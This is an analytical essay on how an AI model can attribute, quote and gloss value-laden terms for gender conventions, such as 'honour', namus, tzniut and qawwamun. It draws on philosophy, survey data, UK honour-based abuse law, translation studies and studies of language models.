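Direct quotation is the clearest form, but it needs a real speaker. A language model can easily invent a plausible remark from a plausible elder, and readers would take it as evidence that someone in the community said it. An assistant with no source for the exact words should use an indirect report.

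The mixed version puts quotation marks around only "modest" and "honour". "Obeys", "guardian" and "protects" carry judgements too, and a reader may assume the writer accepts them because she left them unmarked. Marking all five words would only make the sentence look sarcastic. The version with scare quotes doesn't attribute the words to anyone, so she can often fix it by adding "what the elder calls".

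Indirect reports often lose the speaker as well. "She is regarded as modest" leaves out who regards her that way, and a writer who has to name them may find that only her uncles do. The verb matters too. "Her neighbours recognise her modesty" treats her modesty as a fact, while "Her neighbours claim that she is modest" suggests they could be wrong. "Say", "think" and "call" don't commit the writer either way.

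An attribution can also wear off in the course of a paragraph:

> According to the elder, a modest woman obeys her guardian. She asks him before she travels. Her restraint protects her sisters' chances of marriage.

The first sentence gives the elder's opinion, and the second could be something the observer saw. By the third, a reader can't tell whether the elder or the writer thinks the woman's restraint protects anyone. An assistant creates the same problem when it opens with "traditionally" and then writes four paragraphs of views without saying whose they are.

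### When the judgement leaks through

Research on reported slurs suggests that naming the speaker may not keep the judgement entirely with the speaker. Slurs insult people for belonging to a group. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) compared how offensive slurs and ordinary insults are in three settings: alone, in a sentence of the form "X is a P", and in a report of the form "Y said that X is a P".

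The slurs seemed more offensive than the insults when each appeared alone. The three researchers found that a slur seemed less offensive in the simple sentence than alone, whereas an insult seemed more offensive. Reporting either one reduced the offence without removing it. The drop counts against prohibitionism, the theory that slurs offend because society forbids people to utter them, since a reporter utters the word just as the original speaker did. Rival theories have to explain why people still blame the reporter for some of the offence.

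A second study, *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024), tested Italian slurs and insults in four forms: a plain statement, direct speech with the whole sentence in quotation marks, mixed quotation with marks around only the end of the sentence, and indirect speech with no marks. All three reports were less offensive than the plain statement, but none removed the offence. Indirect speech was more offensive than direct speech for slurs but not for insults. The researchers suggest that people expect a reporter to use quotation marks to distance herself from a slur, because slurs are hate speech, and that they hold it against her if she doesn't.

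It is uncertain how much of this carries over to "modest". The participants judged offensiveness, and "Her neighbours say she is modest" is unlikely to offend a reader. The risk is that the reader will conclude that the writer approves of her, a reaction neither study measured. The thick terms in gender conventions are also often words of praise, and ratings of insults don't show how far readers attribute reported praise to the writer.

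The difference between slurs and insults may still be useful. If the researchers are right about why quotation marks help with slurs, the marks should help less with "modest", which isn't hate speech and which many people use with pride. Readers don't expect a writer to distance herself from an ordinary compliment, so if she puts quotation marks around one, they will probably assume she thinks it's undeserved.

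### "So-called honour"

"So-called" can simply introduce a name, as when a physicist mentions so-called dark matter. But before a word of praise it nearly always expresses doubt, as in "a so-called friend".

The best-known legal example is the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women. Article 42 requires states to ensure that culture, custom, religion, tradition or so-called "honour" can't justify violent crimes. Of these five words, only "honour" has quotation marks and a "so-called" before it. The French text uses *prétendu*, which means "alleged" or "supposed" and rules out the neutral sense that physicists give "so-called". In 2000, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on crimes against women "committed in the name of honour". It didn't put quotation marks around "honour", but "in the name of" already attributes the motive to the criminals.

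The condemnation in "so-called honour" is appropriate in a treaty meant to stop men from using honour as an excuse, but it causes problems when writers use the phrase to describe a society. A writer who said that a Bedouin man had lost his "so-called honour" by deserting his companions in a fight would be sneering at loyalty. Families who value their honour and are appalled by killings in its name may also think the sneer is aimed at them.

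British officials are inconsistent about putting quotation marks around "honour". The Crown Prosecution Service's *‘Honour’-Based Abuse* describes violence and threats "in the name of so-called 'honour'". The UK government's *New laws to protect victims of honour based abuse* keeps the marks but omits "so-called". The new statutory definition puts marks around the whole phrase "honour-based abuse", but only because British drafters mark any term they are defining, not to express doubt about honour.

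The government announced its plan to define honour-based abuse in August 2025. Jacques (2025), in *Honour-based abuse*, reported that the announcement followed years of campaigning by the charity Karma Nirvana, victims and bereaved families. The House of Lords approved the wording on 4 March 2026, and Forced Marriage Research's *Government Action on Honour-Based Abuse* (2026) reproduces it. The definition applies when someone abuses a relative or acquaintance, motivated at least partly by a "perception" that the victim's behaviour shames or dishonours the abuser, the victim, either family or the community. The abuser must also perceive a breach of the community's "accepted norms of behaviour".

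This attribution is skilful because it lets a social worker apply the definition to a father who threatens his daughter over a boyfriend without deciding whether she has dishonoured anyone, or even whether she has a boyfriend. The definition requires only that the father believes she has brought dishonour. The phrase "accepted norms" is weaker because it doesn't specify who accepts them, and the daughter, who belongs to the same community, evidently doesn't.

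The definition is now in section 144 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. Prem (2026) explains in *Honour-Based Abuse and the Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the definition creates no new offence. It is meant to support official guidance and was still not in force on 7 October 2026.

Aneeta Prem, a co-founder of Freedom Charity, uses "honour-based abuse" when she discusses the Act and "dishonour abuse" everywhere else. Prem (2026) writes in *Dishonour Abuse* that the usual term "repeats the perpetrator's excuse", and she wants a name that puts the responsibility on the person who causes the harm. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb said "There is no honour in abuse" when she made the same case in Parliament in December 2025.

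Supporters of the existing term mostly point to what happens when a victim asks for help. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes this abuse as challenging for agencies to identify, and its motive often sets it apart from other abuse. If a teacher phones a frightened pupil's aunt, for example, the aunt may be one of the people watching the pupil. Police recorded nearly 3,000 such offences in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, and they can't compare years if the label keeps changing. The charity Karma Nirvana's *Government Introduces New Legal Definition for Honour-Based Abuse* (2026) welcomes the definition under the old name.

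"Dishonour abuse" isn't a neutral replacement either. It suits a campaigner who wants to condemn the abuse, but someone new to the term might think the victim had done something dishonourable, which is what the abuser thinks. Any name that includes the motive also tempts people to guess at it. In a debate speech republished on the website Parallel Parliament, Baroness Gohir warns against assuming that shame and honour explain a crime just because the perpetrator is, for instance, South Asian.

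When describing a single case, an assistant can avoid most of this dispute by writing, "Her brother threatened her because he believed she had shamed the family. Prosecutors call this 'honour'-based abuse." This wording attributes the belief to the brother and the label to prosecutors, and it states what he did before introducing either.

### True at school

Even when an AI carefully attributes the word "modest", a user may ask outright whether a woman is modest if all her neighbours say she is.

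Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, discusses the same question using the example of a girl of about twelve who wants a crop-top for school. Her parents think crop-tops are too revealing. She tells them they are wrong, because everyone knows that crop-tops are cute and she doesn't want to be a dork. They reply that crop-tops are not cute and that she won't be a dork in her track suit.

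Haslanger thinks the girl is partly right. At her school, how pupils treat each other determines who is cute and who is a dork, and a girl who ignored this would be missing an important fact about her life. But if "cute" only meant "cute to us", her parents wouldn't be disagreeing with her. Haslanger therefore tries out an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, that a claim can be true or false depending on the position of the person assessing it. "Girls who wear crop-tops to school are cute" is then true relative to the daughter's social milieu and false relative to her parents'. A person's milieu consists of the social structures she lives in, whether or not she likes them.

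On this view, "She is modest" can be true for the neighbours and false for a woman who has left the community. If an assistant answers "Yes, she is modest", the reader has to guess whose standard it is using. "By her neighbours' standard, yes" is a better answer, and someone who rejects that standard can accept it too.

Some parents would go further and refuse to sort girls into the cute and the dorky. Haslanger imagines them using the words only with "shudder quotes", for fear of reinforcing the division. Their fear is reasonable, because a girl in a track suit is a dork partly because everyone believes she is one. An assistant that tells thousands of people which clothes are immodest could strengthen that standard in the same way. Other conventions don't depend so directly on what people believe. If a Saudi bride's father must conclude her marriage contract, she will still need him to do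 so even if everyone she knows puts "guardian" in quotation marks.

People can also resist a distinction without rejecting it. Haslanger mentions those who object only to a particular application and those who want to revise the concept. A runner who insists that her clinging suit is modest would belong to the first group, and a believer who thinks people have confused modesty with dress would belong to the second. Neither would want an assistant to call her an opponent of modesty.

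Haslanger sees a difficulty for her own proposal. If the girl is right in her milieu and her parents are right in theirs, it isn't clear what entitles them to criticise her. They might say that some milieus are better than others, perhaps because they allow freer inquiry, but each milieu could come out best by its own standards. An assistant should therefore not present "true in that community" as an answer to the critics. The phrase also implies more agreement within the community than there is. Some pupils at a school think crop-tops are silly but have to live with the consequences of a standard that more popular girls have set.

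### "The culture values obedience"

People within a culture disagree, so "The culture values obedience" is a claim about only some of them. Readers will usually think of fathers, clergy and officials, who speak in public most often and whose words are easiest to find. A wife who obeys out of fear then appears to value obedience.

A writer can nearly always attribute the word more exactly. If it comes from a statute, she can name the law, say where it applies and check whether it is in force. In October 2026, for example, "British law defines honour-based abuse" would have misled readers. A statute shows what officials may do, but it is weak evidence of what anybody believes. If the word comes from a religious authority, "The Southern Baptist Convention teaches that wives should submit" is accurate and allows for the many Baptist couples who ignore the teaching. A movement speaks for its members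 at most. The Obedient Wives Club argued that obedience prevents divorce, and a writer who attributed this to "Malaysian women" would wrongly present the club's view as theirs.

A survey can show how many people share a view. The largest recent one on obedience is in Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026). Ipsos asked 23,268 online adults in 29 countries, between 24 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, to what extent they "personally agree or disagree" that "A wife should always obey her husband". On average, 20 per cent agreed, 57 per cent disagreed and 20 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Ipsos also asked respondents whether they thought more people in their country would agree or disagree, or whether views would be about equal.

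| | Agree | Disagree | Think more people agree | Think more people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 66% | 14% | 68% | 11% |
| Malaysia | 60% | 17% | 58% | 18% |
| India | 52% | 22% | 29% | 31% |
| South Africa | 46% | 33% | 46% | 26% |
| Türkiye | 29% | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| United States | 23% | 50% | 25% | 36% |
| Great Britain | 13% | 68% | 17% | 47% |
| Sweden | 4% | 79% | 8% | 62% |
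| 29-country average | 20% | 57% | 25% | 39% |

The Turkish and Indian figures show why claims about what "society expects" need care. Respondents in Türkiye mostly disagreed with the statement, but more of them thought their compatriots agreed with it than thought the opposite. In India, just over half agreed, yet respondents were almost evenly divided about which way opinion leaned. Someone who asked a few people in either country what everybody thinks could easily get the wrong answer. Mistaken impressions still affect behaviour, since a wife may defer to her husband because she thinks the neighbours expect it. A good report therefore distinguishes what people believe from what they think others believe.

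The average is also easy to misreport. It gives Sweden the same weight as India, so it doesn't mean that one in five people in these countries agree. In countries where fewer people have internet access, online samples tend to contain too many educated city-dwellers, which is a reason to write "respondents" instead of "Indonesians". This distinction is hard to maintain. Malay Mail (2026) attributed the obedience figures to "Malaysian respondents", then in the next sentence wrote about what "a majority of Malaysians" believed.

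The statement contains a thick term, "obey", and a strong "always". Someone who thinks a wife should obey within reason might disagree with it, and so might someone who finds the word "obey" degrading, although they disagree with each other. The King's College London headline *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) omits "always", which makes the view sound milder than the one respondents accepted. The university, whose Global Institute for Women's Leadership ran the survey with Ipsos, includes the word in the text below the headline.

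Ipsos tested a similar idea without the word "obey": "A husband should have the final word on important decisions made in his home". The average hardly changed, with 21 per cent agreeing and 51 per cent disagreeing, but in some countries the wording made a large difference. Agreement in South Africa fell from 46 per cent for obeying to 30 per cent for the final word, while in Thailand it rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Translation may explain part of this, and so may the difference between always obeying a husband and letting him settle important decisions. Saying that South Africans "support male authority" leaves unclear which statement they were responding to, so it is safer to quote the statement.

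Men and women differed less than many readers would guess. Among respondents born from about 1996 onwards, 31 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women agreed that a wife should always obey. Among baby boomers, 13 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women agreed. A report that described men as defending obedience and women as resisting it would therefore misdescribe most of the young men and nearly a fifth of the young women.

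An assistant that has this information could replace "Malaysian culture values obedience" with something like this:

In an online survey around New Year 2026, 60 per cent of Malaysian respondents agreed that "a wife should always obey her husband", and 17 per cent disagreed. In Kuala Lumpur, a court can end a Muslim wife's maintenance if she unreasonably refuses her husband's lawful commands. Sisters in Islam, a Malaysian group, argues from the Quran that marriage should be a partnership.

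This paragraph names the dissenters and gives their argument, which is more useful than ending with "some women disagree". The argument also comes from within Islam, so readers can't easily dismiss it as foreign. The paragraph still leaves out any men who object to the rule and the reasons its supporters value it. Ipsos gives men's and women's answers to this statement only as 29-country averages, so the figures don't show how many of the 17 per cent were wives.

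### Whether language models notice quotation

An assistant has to understand other people's quotations as well as write its own. In 2024 Kristina Gligorić, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish text that uses harmful language from text that mentions it to object to it. The models often failed, and the same error led them to flag people who had quoted hate speech or misinformation to argue against it. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the result is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of how often it happens now.

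Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) used 13,000 questions to test 24 models on a related skill, keeping what a person believes separate from what is true. When a question concerned somebody else's false belief, the newer models were right about 95 per cent of the time. When the user stated a false belief of their own and asked the model to confirm that they held it, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, apparently because the models tended to correct the belief instead. These results are fairly encouraging for sentences such as "The elder thinks that...", but less so for a user who writes, "I believe a wife should obey her husband. How do I explain that to my colleagues?" She may get a rebuttal when she wanted help explaining her own view.

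Both studies used statements that were hateful or factually false, and the word "modest" is neither. A model could do well on such tests and still mishandle a thick term when summarising a text. Suppose a newspaper writes, "Inspectors arrested women they called 'immodest'," and an assistant shortens this to "Inspectors arrested immodest women." The summary still gets the facts of the arrests right, but it presents the inspectors' opinion of the women as the assistant's own.

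## Keeping the local word and adding a gloss

A grandfather in a Turkish town who worries about his family's honour may well use the word *namus*. An English writer who puts "honour" in quotation marks and attributes it to him has already translated him, perhaps into a word that means something different. She can instead keep *namus* and add a short explanation, or gloss. The gloss has to explain to a stranger, in a few sentences, what the grandfather's neighbours learned by hearing the word all their lives.

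### What goes into a gloss

A dictionary offers one or two English equivalents. A reader who wants to understand a convention also needs to know what the word covers, what its opposite is, which cases people usually have in mind, who may apply it and who disputes it. Writers easily forget the opposite, but it shows what kind of failure people worry about and how serious they think it is. If the gloss leaves out who applies the word and who disputes it, one group's judgment will look like a view everyone shares.

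The table gives short answers for *namus* and for the Hebrew *tzniut*, which translators usually render as "modesty".

| | *Tzniut* | *Namus* |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Restraint in dress, speech and contact between the sexes, for men as well as women | Honesty; also a standing that depends on sexual conduct, above all that of a family's women |
| Opposite | *Pritzut*, from a root meaning "to break through" | *Namussuz*, "without *namus*", a serious insult |
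| Typical cases | Sleeves that cover the elbow; a married woman's covered hair | A shopkeeper who doesn't cheat; a daughter who doesn't elope |
| Who applies it | Parents, rabbis and girls' schools; sometimes strangers | Relatives and neighbours |
| Who disputes it | Orthodox Jews who think the strictest dress rules go beyond the law | Feminists who say that a woman is nobody's *namus* |

Neither word matches its English partner closely. The opposite of "modest" can be "boastful", while *pritzut* suggests breaking through a fence. The prophet Micah uses the root of *tzniut* when he tells people to walk humbly with God, and the Talmud applies his phrase to funerals and weddings. A gloss that mentioned only women's clothes would leave this out, but one based on Micah would do little to help a visitor understand a street sign telling women to cover their arms in Beit Shemesh, an Israeli city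 with a large ultra-Orthodox population. Israel's Supreme Court has ordered the city to remove such signs, so Israelis disagree about both what the standard requires and who may apply it.

Orthodox rabbis also disagree about what *tzniut* requires. Pesach Eliyahu Falk's *Modesty: An Adornment for Life* (1998) spends hundreds of pages on the details of women's dress and conduct. Yehuda Henkin objected that much of what Falk presented as law was not law. Both men were devoted to *tzniut*, so a gloss that listed only secular critics would leave out their disagreement.

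Turkish has other words that English speakers translate as "honour". A man can gain *şeref* through his achievements, and *onur* is closer to personal dignity. *Namus* is mostly something to keep or lose. Turkish soldiers have written "The border is *namus*" on hillsides near their posts, a comparison that makes sense only if *namus* is something outsiders can violate and men must guard.

A writer reporting the grandfather's worry might put it like this:

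> His word is *namus*. Turks use it for honesty, and also for a standing that a family can lose through its members' sexual conduct, especially the women's. Relatives and neighbours judge that standing. Many men treat a wife's or sister's conduct as part of their own *namus*, an idea Turkish feminists reject.

The grandfather could accept this description, and so could a feminist. It takes 54 words, which is a lot to spend on one noun.

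### *Qawwamun* in verse 4:34

Verse 4:34 of the Quran, which also contains the disputed word for "obedient", begins by saying that men are *qawwamun* over women. English translators have had to decide how to translate *qawwamun*.

| Translator | Rendering | What it gives men |
|---|---|---|
| J. M. Rodwell (1861) | "superior to women" | Rank |
| Marmaduke Pickthall (1930) | "in charge of women" | Power |
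| Abdullah Yusuf Ali (1934) | "protectors and maintainers of women" | A duty, with some power implied |
| A. J. Arberry (1955) | "managers of the affairs of women" | Power over women's business |
| N. J. Dawood (1956) | "have authority over women" | Power |
| Muhammad Asad (1980) | "shall take full care of women" | A duty |
| M. A. S. Abdel Haleem (2004) | "should take good care of their wives" | A duty, for husbands only |
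| Laleh Bakhtiar (2007) | "supporters of wives" | A duty, for husbands only |

The Arabic word is an intensive form from a verb meaning "to stand". With the preposition used in 4:34, the verb can mean attending to somebody or having charge of them. The Quran uses the same noun with a different preposition in 4:135, which tells believers to stand up firmly for justice. Classical commentators generally read 4:34 as giving men authority over women. The twelfth-century commentator al-Zamakhshari compared husbands to governors who command and forbid their subjects. amina wadud argues that the verse makes men responsible for supporting women, and only if they meet its conditions, one of which is spending their wealth on women.

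A reader with only Pickthall's version would think that Wadud was arguing with the Quran, while a reader with only Bakhtiar's would wonder why al-Zamakhshari describes men as governors. Yusuf Ali's "protectors" brings in the justification that "guardian" carries in English, though it looks like a compromise. He also adds "(strength)" in brackets to explain what God has given men more of, but the Arabic doesn't specify strength, and commentators have proposed other advantages.

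Translators even have to choose the verb. Arabic doesn't need a word for "are" here, so the sentence can be read as a description of men or an instruction to them. "Men are in charge of women" sounds like a statement of fact, while Asad's "shall" and Abdel Haleem's "should" make it an instruction, which a man can fail to follow.

When wadud translates the verse in *Qur'an and Woman*, she leaves *qawwamun* in Arabic. An assistant can do the same and add a gloss:

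> The verse calls men *qawwamun* over women, partly because of what men spend on them. The word can mean looking after someone or being in charge of them. Classical commentators mostly took it to include authority over wives. Some modern scholars, including amina wadud, take it to mean a duty of support, and think it describes a man only if he meets that duty.

This is fairer than any single English noun, though the order and labels still influence readers somewhat. Some readers take "classical" to mean authentic and "modern" to mean watered down, while others take "classical" to mean outdated and "modern" to mean enlightened. Leaving out the dates would be worse, because readers would then assume the two views had always had equal support.

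### Thick translation and insiders' categories

In *Thick Translation*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (1993) gives this way of translating its name. He starts from proverbs in Twi, a language of Ghana, and recommends translations whose notes and glosses place a text in its cultural and linguistic setting. He thinks getting the literal meaning right is "hardly even a first step" towards understanding such sayings. An English reader might know what every word in a proverb means without knowing who would say it to whom, or whether it was a joke.

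Appiah was writing about what American students should learn from African literature. He complains that the easy tolerance of "that's just your opinion" lets them avoid finding out what other people are like. He wants informed respect instead, and points out that people can't know how hard tolerance will be until they have faced the differences. This also applies to *namus*. Someone who hears only that Turkish families "value honour" can easily approve, and may be less comfortable after learning how a daughter can damage that honour.

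His aims include repudiating racism and sexism and extending the American imagination. These aims aren't neutral, and he doesn't claim that they are. An assistant can borrow his technique to explain a convention without adopting his whole programme, but it should notice that a full explanation can serve a purpose.

The American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced the terms "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s to distinguish insiders' categories from analysts'. An emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people it describes, and an etic one uses categories that an analyst can apply anywhere. Pike took the terms from "phonemic" and "phonetic". English speakers let out a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not in "spin", and most never notice. A phonetician can record the difference in any language. In Hindi, the same difference separates *pal*, "moment", from *phal*, "fruit", so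 Hindi speakers can't ignore it.

Pike extended this from sounds to behaviour. An analyst comparing religions might have a box on her form for "married women cover their hair" and tick it for a woman in a wig. Orthodox Jews disagree about whether a wig is acceptable. Many Ashkenazi rabbis allow wigs, while Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel, ruled against them. The analyst needs her form to compare *tzniut* with anything else, but she won't understand this dispute until she learns why the wig matters.

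Pike's distinction doesn't separate neutral words from loaded ones, since both *namus*, an insiders' category, and "patriarchy", an analysts' category, carry a judgement.

### Understanding *tzniut* without living by it

A person has to understand a word to gloss it. Williams's sympathetic observer can understand it by imagining why the community's values matter to its members, without sharing those values. The philosopher A. W. Moore has described what this kind of understanding includes and lacks.

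In *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts* (2006), Moore distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can tell when the concept applies and understand people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to use it herself when she thinks about the world and decides how to live, which roughly means sharing the concerns that give it a point. An anthropologist in Jerusalem has a disengaged grasp of *tzniut* if she can predict that a school will send a girl home for wearing a slit skirt. The headmistress has an engaged grasp, because the slit bothers her and she thinks about *tzniut* when she buys her own skirts.

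People can go from sharing an outlook to only understanding it. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, partly defends Williams's claim that reflection can destroy knowledge. Suppose a pupil at the school knows that her friend's skirt is immodest. She later questions the whole outlook behind dress rules and finds that she can no longer think in those terms. On Williams's view, she has lost knowledge and won't regain it as long as she keeps reflecting in this way. But she still understands the outlook, as an anthropologist or historian can understand one they don't share, and she can see that her earlier judgement was knowledge.

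She can keep the concept, just as Väyrynen's woman can after rejecting the standard behind "chaste". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she might even start using the former praise as a criticism.

Some people would say that neither the anthropologist nor the former pupil fully understands *tzniut*, because full understanding requires commitment. A religious woman may find that covering her hair changes how she thinks about privacy and her marriage, and believe that nobody could learn this from watching her. A more philosophical version of the objection concerns new cases that divide the community. An observer can predict which side will win, but to work out which side is right by the community's own standards, she seems to need to care about what *tzniut* is for.

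The first version is partly right. An observer who has never felt drawn to a practice has missed something, and she would be foolish to tell a woman who covers her hair what it means to her. But if only committed people understood a practice, nobody could know what she was converting to, or what she was rejecting if she left. Falk and Henkin's disagreement is a problem for the second version, because both were committed. Commitment may be necessary for taking part in their argument, but it doesn't settle it. A describer can report both positions with a disengaged grasp, as long as she doesn't say who is right.

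### How glosses go wrong

Turkish parents tell children that it is *ayıp*, shameful or rude, to chew with their mouths open. If a travel writer explained that "Turkish life is governed by the concept of *ayıp*", her readers would imagine a mysterious taboo instead of table manners. Chow's *Translator, Traitor; Translator, Mourner* describes something similar in a literary scene of Chinese ritual mourning, where the old custom, taken out of its usual context, loses its ordinary significance and becomes an absurd spectacle. A writer can avoid this by keeping the foreign word only when English would mislead. If a customer calls her grocer *namuslu*, "honest" is a good translation.

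A gloss can also reintroduce the judgement that the local word was meant to avoid. Calling *tzniut* "the virtue of modesty" praises it, and calling *namus* "the code by which men control women" condemns it. Readers may miss such a judgement in a gloss, where they expect a dictionary definition, even if they would notice it in the main text. The usual remedies for loaded wording, such as saying who holds the view, apply to glosses too.

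Readers disagree about whether they want a gloss. The New York Review of Books' *Glossing Africa* describes African writers discussing whether to include a glossary, a decision that publishers often vet and sometimes make themselves. A gloss implies that the reader is an outsider. A Turkish bride who asks how to reassure her future father-in-law about his *namus* doesn't need the word explained, and may feel that the assistant is treating her as a foreigner.

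In *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues asked bilingual people to rank seven English versions of Spanish and Japanese sentences that have no exact translation. One sentence contained *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. The versions included one that left the word alone, one that explained it, one that paraphrased it, and one that translated it literally as "over-table". On average, people ranked versions with an added explanation highest and versions that only borrowed the foreign word lowest. They often said that sentences with an unexplained foreign word felt incomplete or wrong. Borrowing did better for customs than for most other kinds of sentence, but it seems that a writer who keeps a local word should usually explain it.

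The raters were judging overall quality, and *sobremesa* isn't a morally charged word, so the study doesn't show whether a gloss makes a report more neutral, but it is relevant to length. Explanations became more popular when Bremerman and colleagues asked raters to imagine a textbook and less popular when they asked them to imagine a film, though they still ranked high for film, possibly because some raters ignored the instruction. A midwife who wants to know whose agreement a patient will expect to need is more like a film viewer than a textbook reader. The assistant should answer her question first and explain the local word afterwards, if at all.

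The study also included sentences that don't reveal a person's sex, such as the Spanish *Se fue pa casa*, which one version translated as "He/she went home". A translator who picks "she" in a sentence about asking permission turns a rule for everybody into a rule for women.

The fourth way to go wrong is to treat one region's usage as everybody's. Turkey's 2004 penal code gives a heavier sentence for killings motivated by *töre*, or custom. Women's groups had wanted the law to mention *namus* because they feared that judges would connect *töre* with killings ordered by family councils in the Kurdish south-east, and would treat a husband in Istanbul who killed over *namus* more leniently. A gloss that located *namus* in "traditional eastern villages" would make the same mistake. The word also has a different meaning in Arabic accounts of Muhammad's first revelation, where a relative of his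 wife says that the *namus* that came to Moses has come to Muhammad too. Commentators usually identify this *namus* with the angel Gabriel.

### What language models do with local words

The anthropologist Gareth Barkin tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle Indonesian concepts. He published the results as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI* in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, and describes the work in *The Jakarta Post*. He asked the models in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility and well-being, and about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate. One was *malu*, which dictionaries give as "shame" or "embarrassment". A person may feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. Indonesians regard the feeling as something to cultivate.

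When Barkin asked the three models to define *malu*, their definitions included its social side, but when he used the word in a scenario without asking for a definition, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, says in its summary that such advice could alienate users from their own communities.

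This matters for the gloss method because a good gloss doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will follow it. An assistant could explain *malu* correctly in its first paragraph and then give advice in its third as though the word meant "shyness".

In his newspaper account, Barkin doesn't report how many questions he asked, which versions of the models he used or how often the pattern appeared. He also doesn't compare the models' advice with what Indonesians would have said about the same scenarios, and some Indonesians might well recommend confidence-building too. He blames training data that come mostly from English-language sources in the United States. That is plausible, but answers to prompts can't show where a pattern came from.

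Other evidence is mixed. The Argument found that models gave much the same answers about gender equality in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi and Spanish. For example, they strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's, a view that many people around the world accept. But *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that asking the same question in a different language changed the cultural context of the answer. Both results could be right, because a model might mention different festivals and relatives in Hindi and in French while giving the same answer about daughters. The second study used a language model to judge whether answers differed culturally, so its findings depend partly on how that model classifies cultural differences.

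Even the language of a question doesn't identify a place. An Arabic speaker who asks for the legal age of marriage could be in Rabat or Muscat. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, presents a test of which place a model assumes, using 2,156 such questions in 12 languages about laws, dates, measurements and other facts that vary by place. An assistant that glosses a word for "guardian" may not know which country the user means either, but if it names the country it has assumed, the user can at least correct it.

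Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that certain words will never have a satisfactory equivalent, however good the models become. One example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges somebody's hard work. Its different uses also convey rank and indebtedness, which "good job" loses. They propose representing every use of a word as a point, with similar uses close together, so that the word becomes a cloud of points. A good translation would match the centre of the cloud and keep the pattern of contrasts within it, but they argue that for some words no translation can do both. *Namus* may be one of them, since "honest" suits the grocer and "chaste" suits the daughter, but neither suits both. The argument is still mostly theoretical. They describe a test for cultural and conversational meaning but have yet to report systematic results from it.

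If they are right, the usual ways of scoring translations will miss the problem, because a system that always translates *xīnkǔ le* as "good job" gets full marks if the reference translation does too. *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that when a text was translated into another language and back, common similarity scores considerably understated how much the meaning had shifted, especially in a language with little training data.

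A multilingual assistant also has to decide whether to give the same verdict in every language. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, point out that speakers of two languages can seem to disagree only because their words differ in meaning. One norm is to use the same concept in every language, and another is to follow each language's ordinary usage. Suppose a user asks in Turkish whether a bankrupt but faithful wife has kept her *namus*, and then asks in English whether she has kept her honour. The assistant may give good answers to both if it says "Yes" to the first question and "It depends what you mean by honour" to the second, and it can explain why they differ by keeping the Turkish word in its English reply.

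## Choosing a method, and deciding when to judge openly

An assistant has to choose whether to paraphrase, quote or gloss, and its developer has usually limited that choice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published long documents about how they want their models to behave.

### What the developers ask for

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance, when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should clearly state that slavery is wrong. On sensitive topics the model should avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". It should present less mainstream traditions with context and respect.

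The rule about subjective terms covers the easy cases, such as an assistant calling a custom "barbaric" or "beautiful". But "modest" and "guardian" don't look like opinions, and "guardian" is a legal term in many countries, so a model could produce the sample sentence without using any word that most people would call subjective. The exception for cited sources is also permissive. "Inspectors promoted virtue in the bazaar, according to the ministry" cites a specific source, but some readers will still take "virtue" as a plain description.

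OpenAI also wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance depends on whom you count. In the Ipsos survey, most Malaysian respondents agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, but on average across the 29 countries, most disagreed. An assistant could present obedience as either the majority view or a minority view and arguably follow the rule.

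Localisation makes this harder. OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT to particular countries, beginning with a pilot for students in Estonia. It wants localised systems to reflect cultural norms and values, but OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect only language or tone, not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

Suppose an assistant tells users in one country that a bride needs her protector's agreement, and users in another that she needs a man's permission. Both answers describe the same people and the same marriage rule. On the semantic account of thick terms, the answers differ in meaning, so localisation has changed the substance. On Väyrynen's account, the difference comes from how people use the words, which sounds more like tone. Whether the assistant has broken OpenAI's rule therefore seems to depend on a dispute that philosophers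 haven't settled. It would be safer to count the judgement that the wording carries as substance, because a reader who concludes that the marriage rule protects the bride has picked up a belief that the facts alone don't support.

OpenAI promises to tell users when legal requirements have made it leave something out, and to identify any information it adds. A government that wanted its marriage law to sound kinder could avoid both disclosures by asking for "protector" instead of "guardian", because the change would neither remove nor add information.

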